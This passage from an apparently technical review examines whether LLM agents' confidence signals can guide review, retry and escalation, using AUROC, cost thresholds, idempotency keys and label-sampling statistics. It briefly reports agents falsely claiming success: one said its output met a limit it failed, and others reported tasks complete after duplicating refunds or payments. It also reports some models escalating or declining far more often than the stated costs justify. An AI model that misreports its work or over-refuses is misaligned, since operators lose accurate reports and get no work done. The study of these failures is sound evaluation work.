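The forecasts made during the run show how depth can create a false relationship between confidence and success. Between one quarter and three quarters of the way through, average confidence fell from 0.67 to 0.47 for GPT, from 0.87 to 0.67 for Gemini and from 0.58 to 0.17 for Claude. It fell by similar amounts in successful and failed runs, though Claude's fell slightly further in successful ones. If an agent's confidence falls with every step and its failed runs have more late steps, confidence pooled across all steps will be lower for failed runs even if there is no difference at any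 given depth.

Other signals can drift in the opposite direction. On the telecom tasks, Oh and colleagues found that average uncertainty fell more sharply near the end of failed runs than near the end of successful ones, so an operator can't assume that a late rise in confidence means the agent has solved its problem.

### Stability of repeated conclusions

An agent's stated confidence may also not reflect how easily it would reach a different conclusion. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2-Codex on 11 datasets, each with a yes-or-no research question. The agent analysed each dataset 100 times and answered on a scale from 0 (strong no) to 100 (strong yes). Between runs, the researchers made changes that shouldn't affect the conclusion, such as renaming columns, adding irrelevant ones or telling the agent which answer they expected.

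They then repeated everything on copies of the data with each column shuffled separately. Shuffling destroys any relationship between the columns, so a "yes" on these copies has no support in the data. This gives a test case with a known answer without any labeling.

On five datasets, the agent's answers leaned clearly towards yes on the real data and were quite different on the shuffled copies. On another five, its average answer was below 50. On the remaining dataset, about schools in California, the average was 55.8, just on the side of yes. But the answers varied widely, and their distribution overlapped with the one for shuffled data by 28%. Rewolinski and colleagues had set a limit of 20%. A single run on this dataset could easily have produced a confident report in favour of yes.

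The agent's confidence was a poor guide to how stable its conclusions were across runs. This doesn't directly show that its confidence was a poor guide to correctness, since an agent can make the same mistake in every run. But high confidence in a conclusion is hard to justify if another run would often reverse it.

### Baselines to beat

A validation should compare the confidence signal with simpler scores, using the same labels. For choosing which finished runs to review, the obvious simpler score is length, measured in steps. If length predicts failure as well as confidence does, the operator can use length, which requires no extra computation. If both predict failure, the evaluator can check whether confidence adds information by fitting one predictor with length alone and another with length and confidence, then comparing them on new runs.

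Comparing only runs of the same final length is less useful, because the length often results from the failure. In ALFWorld, almost every run that reaches 50 steps has failed, which leaves few successes to compare with. The airline agent, by contrast, ends conversations itself, and a false claim that a refund has gone through could end one quickly, so its failures might be no longer than its successes.

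For decisions during a run, the baseline should be depth (the number of steps so far), because the final length isn't known yet. Comparing runs at the same step removes the effect of depth. An evaluator who combines step scores into one number should also put random numbers through the same formula, as Matsnev did. If the random numbers give an AUROC well away from 0.5, that result must come from the formula and the lengths of the runs.

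Task category alone can produce a respectable AUROC. Suppose half of the airline's requests are flight changes, of which the agent completes 90%, and half are refunds, of which it completes 60%. A score that is high for every flight change and low for every refund has an AUROC of 0.70. A confidence signal with the same AUROC might reflect only whether the request is a refund. It could still help the airline decide which requests to hand over to staff, but so would a rule that hands over every refund. The airline can check whether the signal adds information beyond task category by computing its AUROC separately for each category.

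Shuffling the outcomes shows how high the AUROC could be by chance. The evaluator randomly reassigns the successes and failures to tasks, recalculates the AUROC, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. All steps of a run must keep the same outcome, because shuffling them separately would treat one 50-step run as 50 independent observations. If tasks have several runs each, the evaluator should also keep each task's runs together when testing differences between tasks.

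A stricter version shuffles outcomes only within each category. In the airline example, a signal that only separates refunds from other tasks would then average 0.70 on the shuffled data, so a useful signal has to score higher than that. For the coding agents, even the simple version is fairly hard to pass. With 100 tasks and 27 successes, 95% of the shuffled AUROCs would fall between about 0.37 and 0.63, so Claude's 0.64 is only just outside the range expected by chance.

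## When can the signal decide whether to retry or escalate?

The airline might use low confidence to choose cases for staff review, pass them to a stronger model, or make the agent try again. The benefit of acting is always the probability that the alternative succeeds minus the probability that the agent's own result is right. A confidence signal estimates only the second probability, so a signal with the same AUROC can be useful for one of these decisions and useless for another.

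### Ranking fills a review queue, calibration sets a threshold

Choosing the most doubtful 5% of cases for staff review requires only a good ranking, assuming staff are about equally good at fixing all of them.

If the airline can choose how many tasks to review, it has to compare the cost of reviews with the cost of errors. Suppose an uncaught error costs 100 and a review that catches every error costs 10. Letting through a task with success probability $p$ costs $100(1-p)$ on average, so a review is worthwhile when the error probability exceeds 10%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove the general rule in *Act or Escalate?*. With calibrated confidence, the threshold that minimizes expected cost is 1 minus the ratio of review cost to error cost, which is 0.90 here. If every score is 0.07 too high, a task scored 0.90 has only an 83% chance of success, so tasks with error probabilities between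 10% and 17% go through unreviewed.

For the earlier Signals A and B, with their five successes and five failures, the total costs are:

| Rule | Signal A (all tasks at 0.50) | Signal B (successes at 0.99, failures at 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| Review the five least confident | 300 on average | 50 |
| Review everything below 0.90 | 100 | 500 |

Signal B is far better when the number of reviews is fixed. It is far worse with the threshold because all its scores are above 0.90, so it triggers no reviews.

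Real reviewers also make mistakes. If they leave a share $e$ of the reviewed tasks wrong, a review costs $10+100e$ and is worthwhile only when $p$ is below $0.90-e$. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) derives the general rule for a classifier that can pass inputs to a costlier one. The first classifier should pass an input on when the second's chance of being right exceeds its own by more than the cost of the handover divided by the cost of an error. If the second classifier's error rate is the same on every task, the first's confidence alone gives the right order for passing tasks on.

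Confidence can put tasks in the wrong order for escalation if the helper is a specialist. Suppose the airline's agent succeeds on 50% of baggage claims and 70% of refunds, and the helper, a stronger model, succeeds on 55% and 95%. Escalating the agent's least confident tasks first would send the baggage claims, gaining 5 successes per 100 tasks, although sending the refunds would gain 25. Jitkrittum and colleagues also warn about tasks that neither model can do better than chance, and about new data on which confidence no longer predicts success as it did before. In such settings, small models trained to estimate the helper's advantage did better than confidence alone. Most versions of these models need labels. One version doesn't, because it learns to predict the helper's confidence instead, but it works only if that confidence is reliable.

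### The value of another attempt

Suppose every attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability $p$, and a reliable check shows whether an attempt worked. A second attempt adds a success only if the first fails and the second succeeds, so it adds

$$(1-p)\times p = p(1-p).$$

The gain peaks at 0.25 when $p = 0.5$ and falls to 0.0475 at both $p = 0.05$ and $p = 0.95$. The tasks with the lowest confidence are therefore often the worst to retry.

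That small gain takes far more retries at the low extreme than at the high one. At $p = 0.95$, the agent retries only one task in twenty, and nearly all of those retries succeed. At $p = 0.05$, it retries almost every task, and each added success takes 20 retries on average. Once a check has found a failure, the operator should therefore retry the tasks with the highest success rates and escalate those with the lowest.

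Without a way to check answers, the operator can only replace the old answer with a new one. If both come from the same distribution, each is right with probability $p$, so the replacement doesn't improve accuracy on average.

A confidence signal lies somewhere between a reliable check and no check. Suppose low confidence flags a share $a$ of the failed attempts at a task and a share $b$ of the successful ones, and the operator replaces every flagged result. The flagged share is $(1-p)a + pb$, and a share $p$ of the replacements succeed. The operator also throws away $pb$ successes. The net gain is

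$$p\big[(1-p)a + pb\big] - pb = p(1-p)(a-b).$$

For a yes-or-no flag, $a-b$ equals $2A-1$, where $A$ is the AUROC among attempts at that one task. A perfect flag gains the full $p(1-p)$, and a random one gains nothing. A signal that only separates easy tasks from hard ones has $a=b$ within each task, so it also gains nothing, even if its pooled AUROC is 0.9. Within-task AUROC is therefore the right measure for unchecked retries. With $p = 0.5$ and a within-task AUROC of 0.63, about what the 7B household agent achieved at equal depth, the gain would be 0.065, compared with 0.25 for a perfect flag.

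A vote can improve on a single fresh answer. If there are only two possible answers and each attempt is right with probability $p$, a majority of three independent attempts is right with probability $3p^2-2p^3$. Voting raises an accuracy of 0.60 to 0.65 but lowers 0.40 to 0.35, because it favors the more common answer. It also works only for answers, not for actions such as the airline's refund, because each attempt would issue another refund.

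New information, such as a failed software test, can also change the odds of success. So can a stronger model, but that model has to be better on the tasks it receives. Ding's simulated cascade failed partly because its most expensive model was no more accurate than the cheaper one.

### Later attempts face harder tasks

When tasks differ in difficulty, the easy ones tend to succeed first, so later attempts are mostly on hard ones. In *The Retry Tax*, Huang (2026) gives an example in which half the tasks have a success probability of 0.9 and half have 0.1. After one attempt, 90% of the remaining tasks are hard, so a second attempt succeeds only 18% of the time. Total completion rises from 50% to 59%. If every task had a success probability of 0.5, it would rise to 75% for the same spending.

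Huang measured the effect with four recorded runs of one GPT-5 coding agent on each of 500 software tasks. Each run started afresh, with no feedback from earlier ones. The calculation goes through the runs in every possible order, stopping at the first success or at a limit on attempts. The last column and the cost per completion for two and three attempts are calculated from Huang's other figures.

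| Attempts allowed | Tasks completed | Cost per completion | Cost per completion added by the last attempt | Success rate of the last attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.7% | $0.70 | $0.70 | 60% |
| 2 | 66.1% | $0.92 | $3.02 | 16% |
| 3 | 68.5% | $1.13 | $6.96 | 7% |
| 4 | 70.0% | $1.32 | $10.14 | 5% |

If every task had a 59.7% chance of success on every attempt, four attempts would complete 97% of the tasks. The average cost also doesn't show how expensive the last completions are. An operator who values a completion at $5 should stop after two attempts, even though the average cost with four is $1.32.

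On tau2-bench's airline and telecom tasks, allowing four attempts raised the cost per completion by about 24%, compared with 90% for this coding agent. In all these cases a program verified each attempt, but the airline has no such program, so it would not know when to stop retrying.

### Trying harder and trying differently

Many models have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much they compute before acting. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested a policy that runs each task at the lowest effort and reruns it at the highest only if an external check finds a failure. Across eight models and four benchmarks, this policy solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest effort. The median cost saving, counting both runs when a task was rerun, was 25.3% on a mathematics benchmark, 41.5% on science questions and 15.5% on software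 repairs.

On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, GPT-5.6-sol's success rate rose from 83.0% to 88.6% while its cost fell by 17.4%. All eight models solved more tasks with the ladder, but four of them cost more to run.

Some of the advantage comes from allowing two attempts. Tasks solved at the lowest effort stay solved, and the rest are retried at the highest effort. A fairer comparison would also give the highest-effort agent a second attempt after a failure. Every model failed at its highest effort on at least one Terminal-Bench task it solved at its lowest, although repeated runs on another benchmark suggest that such reversals are mostly due to chance.

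The ladder also needs a reliable check, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that many deployments lack one. The agent's own checking is a poor substitute. In one task, GPT-5.6-sol at its highest effort reported that its output met a numerical limit, but the output failed the benchmark's automated check of that limit. When models chose an effort level from the task description alone, they did not consistently do better than a random choice.

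Choosing among several remedies is harder still. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk*, ran gpt-oss-120b on 4,181 competition problems in four ways. These are the results for the 423 problems they held out for testing:

| Procedure | Solved | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One direct attempt | 56.3% | 18,200 |
| Repeated self-correction | 78.5% | 47,600 |
| Planner, executor and reviewer | 84.9% | 401,900 |
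| Deliberation among several agents | 88.9% | 622,100 |

After the direct attempt, the model stated the probability that its answer was right. This probability predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.88. The AUROC was 0.73 for predicting which problems needed the planner procedure because both procedures that use less compute had failed, and 0.76 for predicting which problems only deliberation solved.

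Yang and colleagues emphasise a different measure, the area under the precision–recall curve, which was 0.90 for failure but only 0.17 and 0.10 for these two remedies. Much of that drop occurs because only 8.8% and 4.2% of problems belonged to these groups, so a random ranking would score about 0.09 and 0.04.

Despite the AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.76, the model's confidence contained almost no information about which remedy would work. The direct attempt had failed on every problem in both groups, so a score that predicted failure equally well but ordered the failures at random would still reach 0.74 for the planner and 0.73 for deliberation.

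A simpler rule had the model attempt a problem directly if its confidence before answering was 70 or above, and use self-correction otherwise. This solved 78.0% of problems with 45,000 tokens, compared with 73.8% and 71,300 tokens when the same model chose a procedure for each problem. But using self-correction on every problem solved 78.5% with 47,600 tokens, so the confidence rule used only about 5% fewer tokens. An operator should include this baseline, because a remedy that uses few tokens may not need a signal to trigger it.

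### What remains in the conversation

Whether a retry succeeds also depends on what the agent can still see of its earlier failure. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) models an attempt as a chain of steps that must all succeed, and assumes that a failed attempt left in the conversation raises the error rate of each later step. Yang applies the model to published results for a coding agent that solved 76.1% of tasks with one attempt and 81.2% with three. If the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, three attempts would have solved 98.6%. To match the actual 81.2%, Yang's model needs an error rate per step about seven times as high after a failure.

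This is weak evidence that the old conversation does harm. Yang adjusted one unknown to match one number, so a close fit was guaranteed. The same shortfall could occur because the remaining tasks are harder. In Huang's data, success fell from 60% on the first attempt to 16% on the second, even though the agent could not see its first attempt.

In *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents*, Panigrahy, Abkin and colleagues (2026) used tasks that their models reliably completed, which largely ruled out difficulty as an explanation. They interrupted each run with one temporary failure. After an error late in the task, Qwen3 30B completed 28 of 30 runs when it started over and 24 when it continued with an error notice. That difference could be due to chance, but after early failures, continuing succeeded less often than starting over in all three model families.

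Starting over also repeats finished work. After early failures, it used 22% less energy per correct completion than continuing, but after late failures, continuing used 24% less. When the failure came from a tool, going back only to the start of the interrupted turn used the least energy, whether the failure was early or late. The researchers could reset the simulated tools each time, but an airline can't reset a refund it has already issued.

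In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested six small models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. Recording a failed tool call and its error message in the conversation raised the probability of choosing that call again, out of four candidates, from 0.06 to 0.54. The wording of the call caused 83% of the effect. Telling the models not to repeat the call didn't help.

Deleting the failed attempt made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because a model that always picks its most probable output will repeat itself when given the same context. Replacing the failed call with a short description of the problem removed 76% of this effect. Larger models may behave differently.

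However, repeating a call is sometimes right. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) distinguishes temporary errors, for which the agent should make the same call again, from errors that show which value to change. It also cites practitioners who want failed actions kept in the conversation so that the model can avoid repeating them. The operator can't determine from low confidence alone which kind of error occurred.

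### Leaving the decision to the model

An operator could also state the costs and let the model decide when to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on hotel bookings, loan approvals, toxic comments and film preferences. Each prompt stated how accurate a simple prediction rule was for that kind of case. The model made its own prediction, then chose whether to act on it or ask a person. The researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time.

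These implicit thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to more than 100% for two models, for which the fitted line predicted frequent escalation even at perfect accuracy. Larger models weren't consistently more or less cautious, and a model's estimate of its own accuracy didn't predict its threshold.

The researchers then told two models that a wrong action cost four times as much as escalating, which makes 75% the correct threshold. The table shows how often each model made the cheaper choice:

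| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither costs nor extra reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Extra reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and extra reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Training Qwen to write out the cost calculation raised its score to almost 100%, even on a dataset it had not trained on. But the prompt supplied the accuracy, so the model mainly had to read a number and do the arithmetic. Without that number, it made up accuracy figures and scored about 84%.

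Other evidence also suggests that models respond too little to stated penalties. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that frontier models almost never declined to answer, even when extreme penalties for errors made declining the best policy. Confidence does influence the decision, though. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), stated confidence predicted when all four tested models would decline. The models seem to have usable confidence but apply the wrong threshold to it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reports that Wang and colleagues got better results by applying a threshold to the stated confidence afterwards. The airline can apply such a threshold in ordinary software.

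### Actions that may already have happened

A retry can cause harm when the task changes something outside the conversation. Suppose the airline's agent requests a refund and the connection times out. The payment service may not have processed the request, may have completed it, or may still be processing it. Sending the request again would be correct in the first case but would pay the customer twice in the other two.

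*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models in simulated services for payments, email and similar tasks. When an action had gone through but its confirmation was lost, the six strongest models repeated it in only 0.5% of episodes, because they usually checked the records first. When the original request was still in progress, they duplicated it in 56% of episodes. The request wasn't in the records yet, so the agent sent it again and both went through.

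Waiting before checking helps only if the operator knows the longest possible delay. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending a request still created a duplicate. Li also proves that no policy based only on checking and waiting can guarantee exactly one action when the delay has no known limit.

A better remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a service recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. When Li let every kind of request accept a key, the duplicate rate across four models fell from 28% to 4%. After a delayed request, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key created a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left out the key or changed it.

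Checking first still helps when a service doesn't accept keys. In a small simulation, *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) compared immediate retries with a wrapper that checked the records first and also used keys. On a task that included sending a welcome message, at the highest fault rate, duplicates occurred in 72% of runs with immediate retries and 20% with the wrapper. In a separate comparison, checking and never retrying gave about 80% success and 20% duplicates, while checking and then retrying gave 72% and 28%, which suggests that the check helped more than the retry.

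According to *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), a retry after a timeout is justified when the agent has a valid key for the original request, or when there is proof that the request ended without any effect and can't take effect later. In their tests, one small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, reused the valid key in either 39 or 10 of 40 cases, depending on how the prompt described a second, invalid key. Two other models reused the valid key every time. Luna's sensitivity to the prompt's wording is another reason to enforce the rule in software.

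Confidence can't replace a check of the records, because the agent may lack accurate information about what happened. Li's agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated an action. A retry triggered by low confidence can also duplicate an action, even without a timeout. Suppose 600 of 1,000 refunds succeeded and the signal wrongly flags 30% of those 600. Automatic retries could then pay 180 customers twice.

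### Conditions for acting on the signal

Each use of the signal has its own condition:

| Decision | Condition | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over the least confident tasks | The helper improves them at least as much as it would improve others | Jitkrittum and colleagues' rule |
| Review every task below a cost threshold | Confidence is calibrated near that threshold | DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's proof |
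| Retry after a verified failure | A completion is worth more than the next attempt is likely to cost per success | Huang's cost figures |
| Replace an unchecked answer with a new one | The signal separates good and bad attempts at the same task | The formula $p(1-p)(2A-1)$ |
| Choose among several remedies | Evidence shows which remedy helps on which tasks | Yang and colleagues' comparison |
| Repeat an action | A valid key protects it, or the first request has certainly ended without effect | Li's duplicate rates |

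Using a confidence signal to trigger another attempt requires much weaker evidence than using it to let an answer through unchecked. If a poor signal triggers an unnecessary attempt, and the operator keeps the original answer unless a reliable check rejects it, the operator loses only the price of the attempt, which was about 50 cents in Huang's coding runs. If the same signal exempts tasks from review, the operator bears the consequences of every error among them and may never find out, because nobody looks at those tasks.

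For unchecked tasks, the error rate among accepted answers matters more than the AUROC. In the study of financial questions, 5.8% of the high-consistency answers were wrong. If an error cost 100 and a review cost 10, accepting that group would be cheaper than reviewing it, because its error rate is below the break-even rate of 10%. If an error cost 200, the break-even rate would be 5%, and the airline should review the whole group. On GPQA, 48% of GPT-4.1's answers with agreement of at least 0.8 were wrong, so they would need review in either case.

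## How many labels are needed, and when must the check be repeated?

Bounding the error rate of the accepted tasks takes fairly few labels. Suppose the airline handles 6,000 requests a month and can review one in twenty. It draws 300 at random from the tasks it would accept, checks them against the booking and payment records, and finds no errors. If the true error rate were $p$, the chance of finding no errors would be $(1-p)^{300}$, which falls to 5% at about $p = 0.01$. The airline can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most 1% of the accepted tasks are wrong. In general, if $n$ labels contain no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about $3/n$.

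Each error raises the limit. These are the exact binomial limits for 300 labels:

| Errors found | Observed error rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 5.6% |
| 17 | 5.7% | 8.4% |

A two-sided 95% interval for three errors would run from 0.2% to 2.9%. If an error costs ten times as much as a review, the break-even error rate is 10%, and even the last row supports accepting the tasks without review. 29 labels with no errors would have been enough to support that decision.

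A strict target is hard to confirm even when the agent meets it. If the true error rate is 0.5%, half the 1% target, the chance of finding no errors in 300 tasks is 22%. An airline needs about 470 labels to allow for one error and about 630 to allow for two.

AUROC usually needs more labels, because its precision depends mainly on the rarer outcome. With $s$ labelled successes and $f$ labelled failures, a signal near chance has a standard error of about

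$$\sqrt{\frac{s+f+1}{12\,s f}}.$$

| Successes | Failures | Standard error of AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 270 | 30 | 0.06 |
| 150 | 150 | 0.03 |
| 900 | 100 | 0.03 |

The standard error is a little smaller for better signals. An AUROC of 0.75 from 270 successes and 30 failures would have a 95% interval of about 0.65 to 0.85. This rules out a signal that is no better than chance, but the interval is too wide to choose between two decent signals.

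### Where to draw the labels

Ordinary operations tend to produce labels for low-confidence tasks. If the airline learns outcomes only for the tasks it hands to staff, it can't measure the error rate of the answers it accepts. Those answers can contain most of the errors, as they did for the financial questions, where 60% of errors had high consistency. An airline that wants to accept answers without staff review should therefore use most of its labels on high-confidence tasks.

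The airline then has to reweight the labels to estimate the overall error rate. Suppose the signal accepts 4,500 of the 6,000 tasks and flags 1,500. The airline labels 250 random accepted tasks and finds 5 errors, then labels 50 random flagged tasks and finds 20. The raw error rate is 25/300, or 8.3%, which is too low because accepted tasks are over-represented. Each accepted label represents 4,500/250 = 18 tasks and each flagged label represents 1,500/50 = 30, so the estimated total is 5 × 18 + 20 × 30 = 690 errors, an error rate of 11.5%. In general, a label's weight is 1 divided by the task's probability of selection. For AUROC, each success–failure pair counts in proportion to the product of its two weights.

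Very unequal weights waste labels. A standard measure of this loss is the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, where $w$ is the weight of each label. It is 286 for the design above, but would have been about 18 if the airline had labelled 290 flagged tasks and 10 accepted ones.

Some sampling methods concentrate on doubtful tasks. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026) presents GLIDE, a software library for estimating averages from a few human labels and many proxy labels. One of its samplers selects tasks in proportion to the proxy's uncertainty, which can make the overall average more precise. But if the airline used low confidence as the measure of uncertainty, few labels would fall in the accepted set.

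### Choosing and checking on the same labels

The limits above assume that the airline fixed its threshold before seeing the labels. If it tries many thresholds and keeps the one with the fewest errors, that low error rate is partly due to luck.

Li and Long (2026) measured this effect in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*. They used 150 labelled school mathematics problems to choose the best of 25 setups for running GPT-4.1 mini, then calculated a 95% upper limit on its error rate from the same labels. Over 3,000 random splits of the data, the error rate on the remaining problems exceeded the limit 22.5% of the time. For setups fixed in advance, it exceeded the limit between 4% and 7% of the time on average.

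The simplest remedy is to choose the threshold on one sample and calculate the limit on another. An operator who must use one sample can divide the allowed 5% chance that the limit is wrong by the number of thresholds compared. With ten thresholds, supporting an error rate of at most 1% takes about 530 labels without an error instead of 300.

Li and Long offer a guarantee that holds even if the operator checks the results after every label, changes setup and stops at any time, but it requires many more labels. With four candidate setups and an error rate of 5%, their formula requires 1,387 labels to bring the upper limit on the error rate down to 10%. With a single setup and a sample size fixed in advance, roughly 110 would be enough. Much of this gap arises because their formula is simple. On one dataset where the held-out error rate was 3.9%, it gave a limit of 10.9%, while a sharper method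 with the same protection gave 6.7%.

Finding out which of two setups is better can take far fewer labels than bounding both error rates. Li and Long compared single answers from Qwen2.5-7B with a vote over nine answers on the same problems. By measuring the difference on each problem, they established that voting was better after 935 labels. They would have needed about 21,000 if they had waited until separate limits on the two error rates no longer overlapped. An airline comparing two confidence signals should likewise test both on the same tasks.

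### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small labelled sample to correct the average of a cheap proxy. Suppose the airline labels 300 random requests out of 6,000 and has a judge model's verdict on every request. The calculation has three steps:

1. Average the proxy over the tasks without labels. The judge passes 90% of them.
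2. On the labelled tasks, average the label minus the proxy. The judge passes 91% of these but only 84% really succeeded, so the average gap is −7 percentage points.
3. Add the two. The estimated success rate is 90% − 7% = 83%.

The labels alone would give 84%. The estimate is slightly lower because the judge passed a higher share of the labelled tasks than of the others, which suggests that the labelled sample was a little easier than average.

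The gain in precision depends on the judge. Suppose it wrongly passed 27 of the 300 labelled tasks and wrongly failed 6. The standard error is then 1.9 points instead of 2.1, which makes the 300 labels worth about 370. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the proxy's contribution by a factor $\lambda$, chosen to minimise the variance:

$$\text{estimate} = \bar{Y}_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\,\big(\bar{f}_{\text{unlabelled}} - \bar{f}_{\text{labelled}}\big),$$

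where $Y$ is the label and $f$ the proxy. Here the best $\lambda$ is about 0.65, which gives an estimate of 83.4% and makes the labels worth about 410. A useless proxy gets a $\lambda$ near zero, leaving the ordinary average of the labels.

Merad and colleagues tested a related estimator in a simulation with a true average of 0.55 and a proxy average of 0.50. Each of the 1,000 runs had 500 tasks with true labels and 1,000 with only proxy labels. The estimator's 90% intervals contained the true average about 90% of the time, however weakly the proxy correlated with the true labels. Intervals from the proxy alone almost never contained it, and more proxy labels would only narrow them around the wrong value.

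They also tried the method on R-Judge, 568 conversations that experts had labeled safe or risky. A judge model labeled 65.5% of them risky, compared with 52.5% for the experts. Despite this bias, adding the model's verdicts made 100 expert labels as useful as 143 to 157 expert labels alone.

For the airline, GLIDE is most useful when applied to the accepted set alone, with the error rate as the average to estimate. Merad and colleagues advise at least 50 labels per group for the usual intervals. When the sample contains only a handful of errors, the exact limits in the first table are safer, even with more than 50 labels per group. GLIDE estimates averages, so it doesn't directly give an AUROC.

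The method corrects the proxy's bias but not a biased choice of tasks to label. *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Meta, where experts reviewed messaging accounts for scams. The review queue overrepresented accounts that had already looked suspicious. Experts found scams in 31.9% of the reviewed accounts, but the figure fell to 3.0% after reweighting to match the full population. Prediction-powered inference without that reweighting gave 10.7%. (Meta altered the published figures for confidentiality but preserved their relative sizes.) Even the 3.0% is uncertain, because the weights were so unequal that the effective sample size failed the team's check.

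### Screening a signal and repairing its scale

A sample of a few hundred labels can also reveal a signal that doesn't work at all. Cacioli (2026), in *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, tested 20 models on 524 questions. After each answer, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet on it. The screen classifies models using measures such as the share of answers kept and the correlation between keeping an answer and being right:

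| Class | Models | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 14 | 0.62 |
| Indeterminate | 3 | 0.55 |
| Invalid | 3 | 0.36 |

Cacioli then repeated the test 1,000 times, applying the screen to a random half of the questions and measuring AUROC on the other half. The median gap between valid and invalid models was 1.77 standard deviations, and it never reversed. The screen and AUROC both measure whether confidence goes with correctness, so their agreement is not very surprising. Only three models were invalid, and one, DeepSeek-R1, had an AUROC of 0.03. Reversing its answers would give 0.97, far better than any other model, so it may have misread the options.

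The screen needs correctness labels, and more of them for more accurate models. Cacioli estimates that models with accuracy above 95% may require 1,000 or more questions. A model with 95% accuracy gets only about 26 of 524 questions wrong, and the screen depends partly on how many of those wrong answers the model withdraws. Seven of the 20 models withdrew fewer than five wrong answers.

Once a signal ranks tasks reasonably well, even fewer labels can improve its calibration. The truth-anchored scores of Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, come from a small neural network that learns to turn a raw score into a probability of being correct. They tested ten signals with Ministral-3-8B. These are the average changes, in percentage points:

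| Dataset | Calibration error, all labels | Calibration error, 32 labels | AUROC, all labels | AUROC, 32 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | −17.5 | −12.8 | +3.2 | −0.8 |
| SciQ | −26.7 | −22.1 | +5.5 | −0.8 |

Srey and colleagues call the loss from using 32 labels minimal, which seems fair for calibration but not for ranking. Ranking got slightly worse instead of better. On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure subjects, using 32 labels lowered the average AUROC by 6.1 points.

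They also report little loss when up to 30% of the labels are wrong. But on TriviaQA, training with half the labels corrupted reduced calibration error by 22.8 points, more than training with clean labels did. If corruption means flipping a label, flipping half of them leaves no information about which answers are right, so the network can only learn to score every answer near 0.5. Those scores look well calibrated when about half the answers are right. An operator should therefore also check AUROC before concluding that noisy labels were good enough.

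### Testing whether extra information helps

If an airline adds inputs to a trained predictor, such as the agent's internal activations, a better score on new data does not always mean that those inputs contain new information.

Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with image classifiers in *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*. Routing here means how a network directs information through its own layers, not the escalation of tasks to another model. They kept each classifier's real confidence and routing data but replaced the correctness labels with random ones, drawn with probabilities that depended only on confidence, so routing couldn't add any information about the labels. Yet a small neural network given both confidence and routing appeared to beat one given only confidence in 308 of 600 tests.

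The false gains arose because the researchers' software kept the version of each network that had the best accuracy during training, but compared the networks by log loss, which also depends on the exact probabilities. The network given only confidence often reached its best accuracy early, before its probabilities were good. In a follow-up with identical training runs, choosing the version by log loss reduced the false gains from 50 of 120 to none. When random numbers replaced the routing data, the same change reduced them from 80 of 120 to none.

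The corrected comparison, however, missed a small real signal in all 40 tests that contained one, so a result of "no gain" is weak evidence that an input is useless. The airline can copy the method by drawing artificial outcomes from its current predictor's probabilities and running its entire comparison on them. If the new input still seems to help, the comparison is faulty.

### What makes an old check invalid

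A labelled check applies only to the model, prompt and mix of tasks it was run on. When the provider releases a new model version, the old threshold may accept a very different group of answers, as happened between GPT-4.1 and its mini version. Changing the prompt can matter just as much, since the small Qwen models gave nearly unrelated confidence scores when asked in different formats. The check also needs repeating when something outside the model changes, such as a refund system that starts rejecting valid requests.

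New kinds of task are harder to judge from existing studies. Each of Cacioli's valid models had an AUROC below 0.55 on at least one of six types of question, but the models made only about four to ten errors per type, so chance alone would produce such a result for most of them. The transfer results of Srey and colleagues are clearer. On PopQA, adjusting the raw score with PopQA labels reduced its calibration error by 21.6 points, while adjusting it with TriviaQA labels reduced the error by only 9.4 points.

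Using the signal can also undermine later checks of it. Once low-confidence tasks go to staff, only those tasks get labels, and reweighting them cannot make them represent the accepted tasks if none of the accepted tasks could have been selected for labeling. If the airline recorded outcomes after staff had corrected the mistakes, low-confidence tasks would appear to succeed more often than high-confidence ones, and a good signal would look reversed. The airline should record what the agent did before anyone fixes it, and keep reviewing a small random share of accepted tasks.

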